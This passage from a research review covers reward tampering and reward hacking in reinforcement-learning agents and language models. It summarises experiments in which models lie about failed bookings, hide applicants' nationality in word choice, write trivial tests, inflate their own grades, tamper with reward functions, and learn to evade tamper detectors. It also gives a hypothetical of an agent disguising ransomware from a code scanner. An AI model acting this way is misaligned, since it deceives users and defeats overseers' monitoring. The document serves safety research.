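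Researchers can measure this corruption exactly by comparing the number the program wrote with the number the agent read. They cannot tell whether the agent meant to move a block or bumped into it, so Kumar and colleagues recommend comparing each agent with a baseline. They also argue that the blocks can represent tampering with the reward function itself, because an agent that rewrote the function would read the same numbers as one that falsified the function's output at every step.

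Uesato and colleagues used REALab to test decoupled approval, in which the agent takes one action and learns from feedback on another. In their main task, small apples worth 1 lie in a large room, and a large apple worth 10 lies behind a locked door. Collecting the large apple ends the episode, so the best plan is to gather the small ones first. The researchers counted an episode as tampering if the feedback the agent read was ever wrong by more than 10.

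| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, secure reward channel | 6% | 14.8 |
| Ordinary training, reward stored in blocks | 78% | 1.0 |
| Approval of the action taken, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval of the action taken, policy gradients | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradients | 6% | 13.7 |

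The agent with the secure channel had nothing to gain by moving the blocks, so its 6 per cent is probably the rate of accidental moves. The ordinary agent without that protection pursued the blocks and mostly ignored the apples.

Much of the improvement came from using approval, even without decoupling. Approval-based agents choose each action only for the immediate approval it brings. An agent that received approval for its own actions gathered apples without seeking out blocks, but when its route brought it close to one, it moved the block to raise its reading. Decoupling removed most of the remaining tampering, and with policy gradients it reduced the rate to that of the secure agent.

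The conditions suited decoupled approval. The approval came from a network that had already learned the task from true rewards, so it was reliable for every action. Moving a block also adds roughly the same amount to the feedback whichever action the agent asks about, as the method's proof assumes.

### Agents that look one step ahead

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, tested a similar idea without decoupling. Ordinary reinforcement learning chooses an action for its immediate reward plus all the rewards expected later. Their method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, chooses an action a in state s to maximise

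r(s, a) + approval(s, a),

where the approval is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. An action can still affect the rewards that arrive at later steps, but those rewards are not part of what the agent maximises when it chooses the action. It therefore has no incentive to prepare a later act of tampering.

One of their tests is a grid world, based on a model by Armstrong, in which input tampering is possible. The agent should push one of two boxes into a hole. It earns 1 for each box and loses 0.01 per step, and a camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in. If the agent first blocks the camera's view with a box, it can push both boxes into the hole. This earns an extra reward of 1, which outweighs the step penalty if it takes fewer than 100 extra steps.

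An agent that planned far enough ahead blocked the camera. The one-step agent delivered a single box, because blocking the camera brought it no immediate reward or approval. When the researchers made the approval less accurate, the agent had to plan further ahead to solve the task. Even with very noisy approval, some planning horizons were long enough for the agent to solve the task but too short for it to learn to block the camera.

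In another test, a language model helped create its own reward function. Gemini 1.5 Flash, a model from Google, wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another model scored the tests for correctness, but not for how much of the problem they covered. With ordinary training, Gemini learned to write correct but trivial tests, some of which had the same answer every time, and then code that passed them without solving the problem. It earned a high observed reward but did badly on hidden tests. With the same feedback, the one-step version earned less observed reward but did better on the hidden tests. Farquhar and colleagues trained each version ten times.

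This is close to reward function tampering, because the tests determine the later reward and the designers expected them to represent the problem. But the designers had asked the model to write the tests, so it did not have to break into anything.

The approval must not depend on the action's outcome. In a third task, Gemini had to rewrite a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accept or reject it using only the rewritten text. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while cash flow predicted it 70 per cent of the time. Ordinary training taught the model to hide the nationality in its choice of words. It described one Welsh applicant as having "a very low debt-to-income ratio", but warned that an English applicant with identical finances had little disposable income left.

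The one-step version did not hide signals in the rewritten text when another model judged that text directly. But when Farquhar and colleagues based the approval on the decision a frozen copy of the model then made, the hidden signals returned. The model being trained had learned to write summaries that influenced the frozen copy.

The method also does not stop exploits that need only one step. A model can still write code that recognises each test and returns the expected answer, or mislead whoever gives the approval. Farquhar and colleagues intend the method for systems that people can no longer evaluate reliably. They do not recommend it for current systems, because it also prevents a model from learning good strategies that its overseers do not understand.

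### A reward that the agent can reset

Metoyer's agents with simulated needs could tamper with the input to their reward function, because one action reset all the needs to zero. This reset led to failure in both tasks Metoyer tried. In the second task, agents had to unlock a door and pick up a ball. All 20 agents learned the task without the reset, and none of the 20 did with it.

In the first task, under one training setting, 11 of 20 agents with no simulated needs learned to unlock the door and reach the goal from the task reward alone. When agents were also rewarded for relieving simulated needs, all 20 succeeded. When they could also reset those needs, only 1 of 20 did, fewer than without the added reward.

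It is less clear whether the agents learned to seek the reset. All 80 agents that could use it in the first task did so, but an agent choosing at random among its seven actions would use it on about 14 per cent of steps. When their needs grew at the slower rate, the trained agents used it on 6 to 10 per cent of steps, depending on the training setting. When their needs grew at the faster rate, they used it on 19 to 27 per cent. Metoyer therefore prefers to say that the agents failed to learn the task and adjusted their use of the reset to the rate at which their needs grew.

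In replays, the trained agents collected 93 to 96 per cent of the most they could earn by relieving needs, but the best plans that also solved the task earned about twice as much in total. Metoyer's untested explanation is that nearly random behaviour may have earned so much of the easy reward that the rare reward for reaching the goal had little effect on training.

Charging the agent for each reset changed the outcome sharply:

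| Cost per reset | Agents that learned the task | Typical share of steps spent on resets |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 of 20 | 6.1% |
| 0.01 | 3 of 20 | 4.3% |
| 0.1 | 20 of 20 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 20 of 20 | 0% |

In a simplified version of the task, an ideal agent would stop using the reset once the penalty for using it exceeded about 0.011. Metoyer expected trained agents to be less sensitive to the penalty and predicted that only 3 of 20 would learn the task at a penalty of 0.1, but all 20 did.

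The experiments used a single learning algorithm and did not include an agent with a utility function over the state of the world. The same is true of two other studies from 2026 that Metoyer describes. In one, by Osei, an agent in a simulated cleaning task earned almost the maximum reward by gaming a cheap sensor, but never achieved the real objective. In the other, by Çağatan and Zhao, language models played text versions of small worlds designed to test AI safety. Training locked the models into strategies that earned reward early, before they had discovered safer ones.

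### Language models that set their own reward

Some training methods ask a language model to evaluate its own work. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* tests what happens if the model's own grade becomes its reward. The researchers trained two fairly small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, on arithmetic, judging whether film reviews were positive, and summarising news articles. They compared three kinds of training:

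- The model gives an answer, and an outside measure of its quality is the reward.
- The model also grades its answer, but training ignores the grade and uses the outside measure.
- The model's grade is the reward.

In the last case, suppose honest grades average at most r and rewards are discounted by a factor of γ per step. An ideal reward-seeker that always awards itself 1 gets a total discounted reward of 1/(1 − γ). If it grades honestly once and awards itself 1 from then on, it can expect at most r + γ/(1 − γ), which is lower by 1 − r. Grading honestly at any step therefore lowers its expected reward unless its work is already perfect.

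On the summaries, Llama's reward rose to about 0.95 while measured quality stayed near 0.05. When training used the outside measure of quality instead, quality reached about 0.20. The gap between grade and quality was about 0.92 when grades set the reward and 0.55 when training ignored them, so more than half of the gap was present without any incentive to inflate grades. Inflation was smaller on tasks with clear answers, at about 0.20 on the film reviews. Mistral still got 75 per cent of the arithmetic right while inflating its grades.

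The fall in quality can occur even if the model does not seek reward. The training method reinforces an answer according to how far its reward exceeds a running average. Once every answer receives a reward of nearly 1, none exceeds the average by much, so the model stops learning which summaries are better.

Here the designers gave the model complete control of its reward, so it did not need to find a way to seize it. Denison and colleagues (2024) tested whether a language model would seize control itself. They trained models on a series of tasks whose rewards were easy to game, beginning with flattery, and then looked for more serious tampering. Some models went on to tamper with their own reward function. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, point out that this happened only very rarely and after a carefully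 designed sequence of training tasks. The study shows that gaming can develop into tampering, but not that it commonly does.

### Users who supply the reward

Williams and colleagues studied a more ordinary source of reward, the thumbs-up or thumbs-down that a user gives a chatbot. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct in repeated rounds, making responses that simulated users liked more likely and those they disliked less likely. The model had already received safety training and at first behaved well in most of the test conversations, but within a few rounds it learned harmful ways to please the users.

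The conversations allowed different kinds of influence, which the general term "manipulation" can obscure:

- **Support for bad habits.** Some users wanted encouragement to take drugs or steal, and approved when they got it. The model gamed their feedback by giving them what they already rewarded.
- **Failed bookings.** A booking tool returned an error that the user could not see. The model learned to say that the booking had succeeded, which is a form of input tampering, because it gave false information to the person supplying the reward.
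- **Risky decisions.** Users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. In the simulation, those who tried it had a good experience and rated the later conversation more highly. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, so it raised its reward by changing what the users did.

In the conversations about bad habits, the researchers also varied how many users would reward harmful encouragement. Even when only 2 per cent of users would do so, the model learned to recognise them from descriptions of their character, and it gave everyone else sensible advice.

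Training on user approval favours models that tailor their advice to each user, even when this harms vulnerable users. Suppose that 98 users in 100 approve only of sensible advice and 2 approve only of encouragement. A model that gives everyone sensible advice gets 98 approvals, one that encourages everyone gets 2, and one that tailors its advice to each user gets all 100. The harmful encouragement doesn't reduce approval from the other users, so a low average rate of harm is weak evidence of how the model treats the vulnerable ones.

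Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often did not detect the change. When 2 per cent of users were vulnerable, the trained model scored no worse than the original. When the researchers let the model reason before answering, it almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user. They could not establish whether this reasoning caused its behaviour.

Other language models played all the users in these experiments. Williams and colleagues argue that real users need to resemble the simulated ones only occasionally for the results to apply, because the model learned harmful behaviour from so few vulnerable users. They saw similar increases in harmful behaviour when they trained Google's Gemma 2 models of up to 27 billion parameters. They did not test a model that treated a thumbs-up as uncertain evidence of what was good for the user.

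### Penalties for what a monitor can see

Metoyer could penalize the exact action that tampered with the reward. Designers usually have to detect tampering before they can penalize it, and an agent may learn to evade the detector instead of learning not to tamper.

In REALab, Uesato and colleagues trained a network to recognise tampering, subtracted a penalty from the reward according to its estimate, and ended the episode if the estimated probability passed 50 per cent. The detector identified every episode in which an ordinary agent that had not trained against it tampered. A new agent trained against the detector tampered in 84 per cent of episodes, and in 46 per cent it did so without ending the episode. It had learned to move each block a little at a time. The detector helped only when the agent had no incentive to tamper. Adding it to the agent with the secure reward channel reduced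 accidental corruption from 6 to 2 per cent of episodes.

Williams and colleagues got a similar result when they used another language model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data. In the booking task, the chatbot stopped lying about successful bookings but began to discourage users from booking at all, for example by mentioning bad weather at their destination, and the filter often let this through. Adding ordinary safety training data, even as 75 per cent of the total, did little to reduce harmful encouragement but improved the model's scores on safety tests.

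The loan experiment is weaker evidence that monitoring teaches concealment. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality, and the model conveyed it through hidden signals instead. But the model also used hidden signals in one run where Farquhar and colleagues accidentally reversed the penalty, rewarding the model for mentioning nationality. They think the model already tended to avoid mentioning nationality before training.

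Farquhar and colleagues nevertheless warn that more capable systems could learn to hide bad behaviour instead of avoiding it. They imagine an agent that is trained to make a profit with a computer and starts emailing ransomware. A basic scanner of outgoing code would detect this. But if designers trained the agent against the scanner, the agent might learn to compress the code so the scanner missed it.

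### How today's reward models differ from value learning

Developers often train language models with a *reward model*, a separate network that learns from people's judgements. In a common method, people compare pairs of answers, and the network learns to give each answer x a score R(x). The predicted chance that a person prefers x to y is

1 / (1 + e^(−(R(x) − R(y)))).

Developers then train the language model, which they call the policy, to write answers with high scores.

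This resembles value learning in that nobody has to write the reward function by hand. The reward model is trained on human judgements as evidence of what is good, and it extends them to answers that nobody has judged. But it usually produces a single estimate, whereas Dewey's value learner keeps a probability for each candidate utility function.

Suppose 60 per cent of the drinks assistant's judges prefer an answer that makes tea and 40 per cent prefer one that makes coffee. The formula fits these judgements if tea scores higher than coffee by the natural logarithm of 0.6/0.4, or about 0.41. If those are the only options, a policy trained to get the highest score will always make tea. The small difference might mean that people have different tastes or that the judges were guessing what one owner wanted, and the scores do not show which.

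A value learner in the same position would work out that asking the owner is worth more than guessing. The trained policy will ask only if the reward model scores questions highly. Developers can train several reward models and average their scores, but the policy then maximises that average. It still has no beliefs about which reward model is right, and no reason to seek evidence that would help it find out.

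As long as the reward model stays fixed and the policy cannot access its code, the policy's outputs cannot change the reward function, so training does not reinforce tampering with it. Training can still reinforce answers that the reward model overrates, including false reports. For example, a reward model that receives only the conversation cannot check whether a booking succeeded, so it may give a convincing lie a high score.

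Farquhar and colleagues note that developers usually deal with reward hacking by noticing bad behaviour and changing the reward. Kumar and colleagues point out that alternating between collecting data and training gives the agent a new opportunity to influence its training, because its current behaviour can affect the feedback it learns from later. In Armstrong's terms, the whole process is likely to be riggable.

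Each round of training nevertheless rewards the policy only for its scores from that round's reward model. If no episode continues into the next round, training does not favour answers that would make the next reward model easier to satisfy. The policy resembles the current-reward-function agent that ignores correction, which plans as though its reward function will never change. The similarity is limited to what training reinforces, and Farquhar and colleagues warn that a model with a character of its own might pursue reward hacks that its training did not directly encourage.

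None of the experiments with REALab, simulated needs or language models compares a plain reward maximiser with an agent that keeps beliefs about several utility functions. The closest comparisons are much simpler. Everitt and Hutter's simulation had 20 states and gave the agent exact beliefs, and Armstrong and colleagues' counterfactual agents already knew how likely each parental answer was. Opryshko and colleagues trained agents to screen their own data, but each agent did this using its current estimate of value rather than several candidate utility functions. The Minecraft assistant inferred its partner's goal but could not alter its reward.

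Uesato and colleagues give a practical reason for the gap. Designs that infer a hidden reward function need accurate estimates of their own uncertainty, which are difficult to get from neural networks, while decoupled approval needs only a small change to existing training methods. Kumar and colleagues hoped other researchers would use REALab to test designs meant to prevent tampering, including assistance games. In such a test, a value learner would have to infer the worth of an apple from a reward it could change by moving a block.
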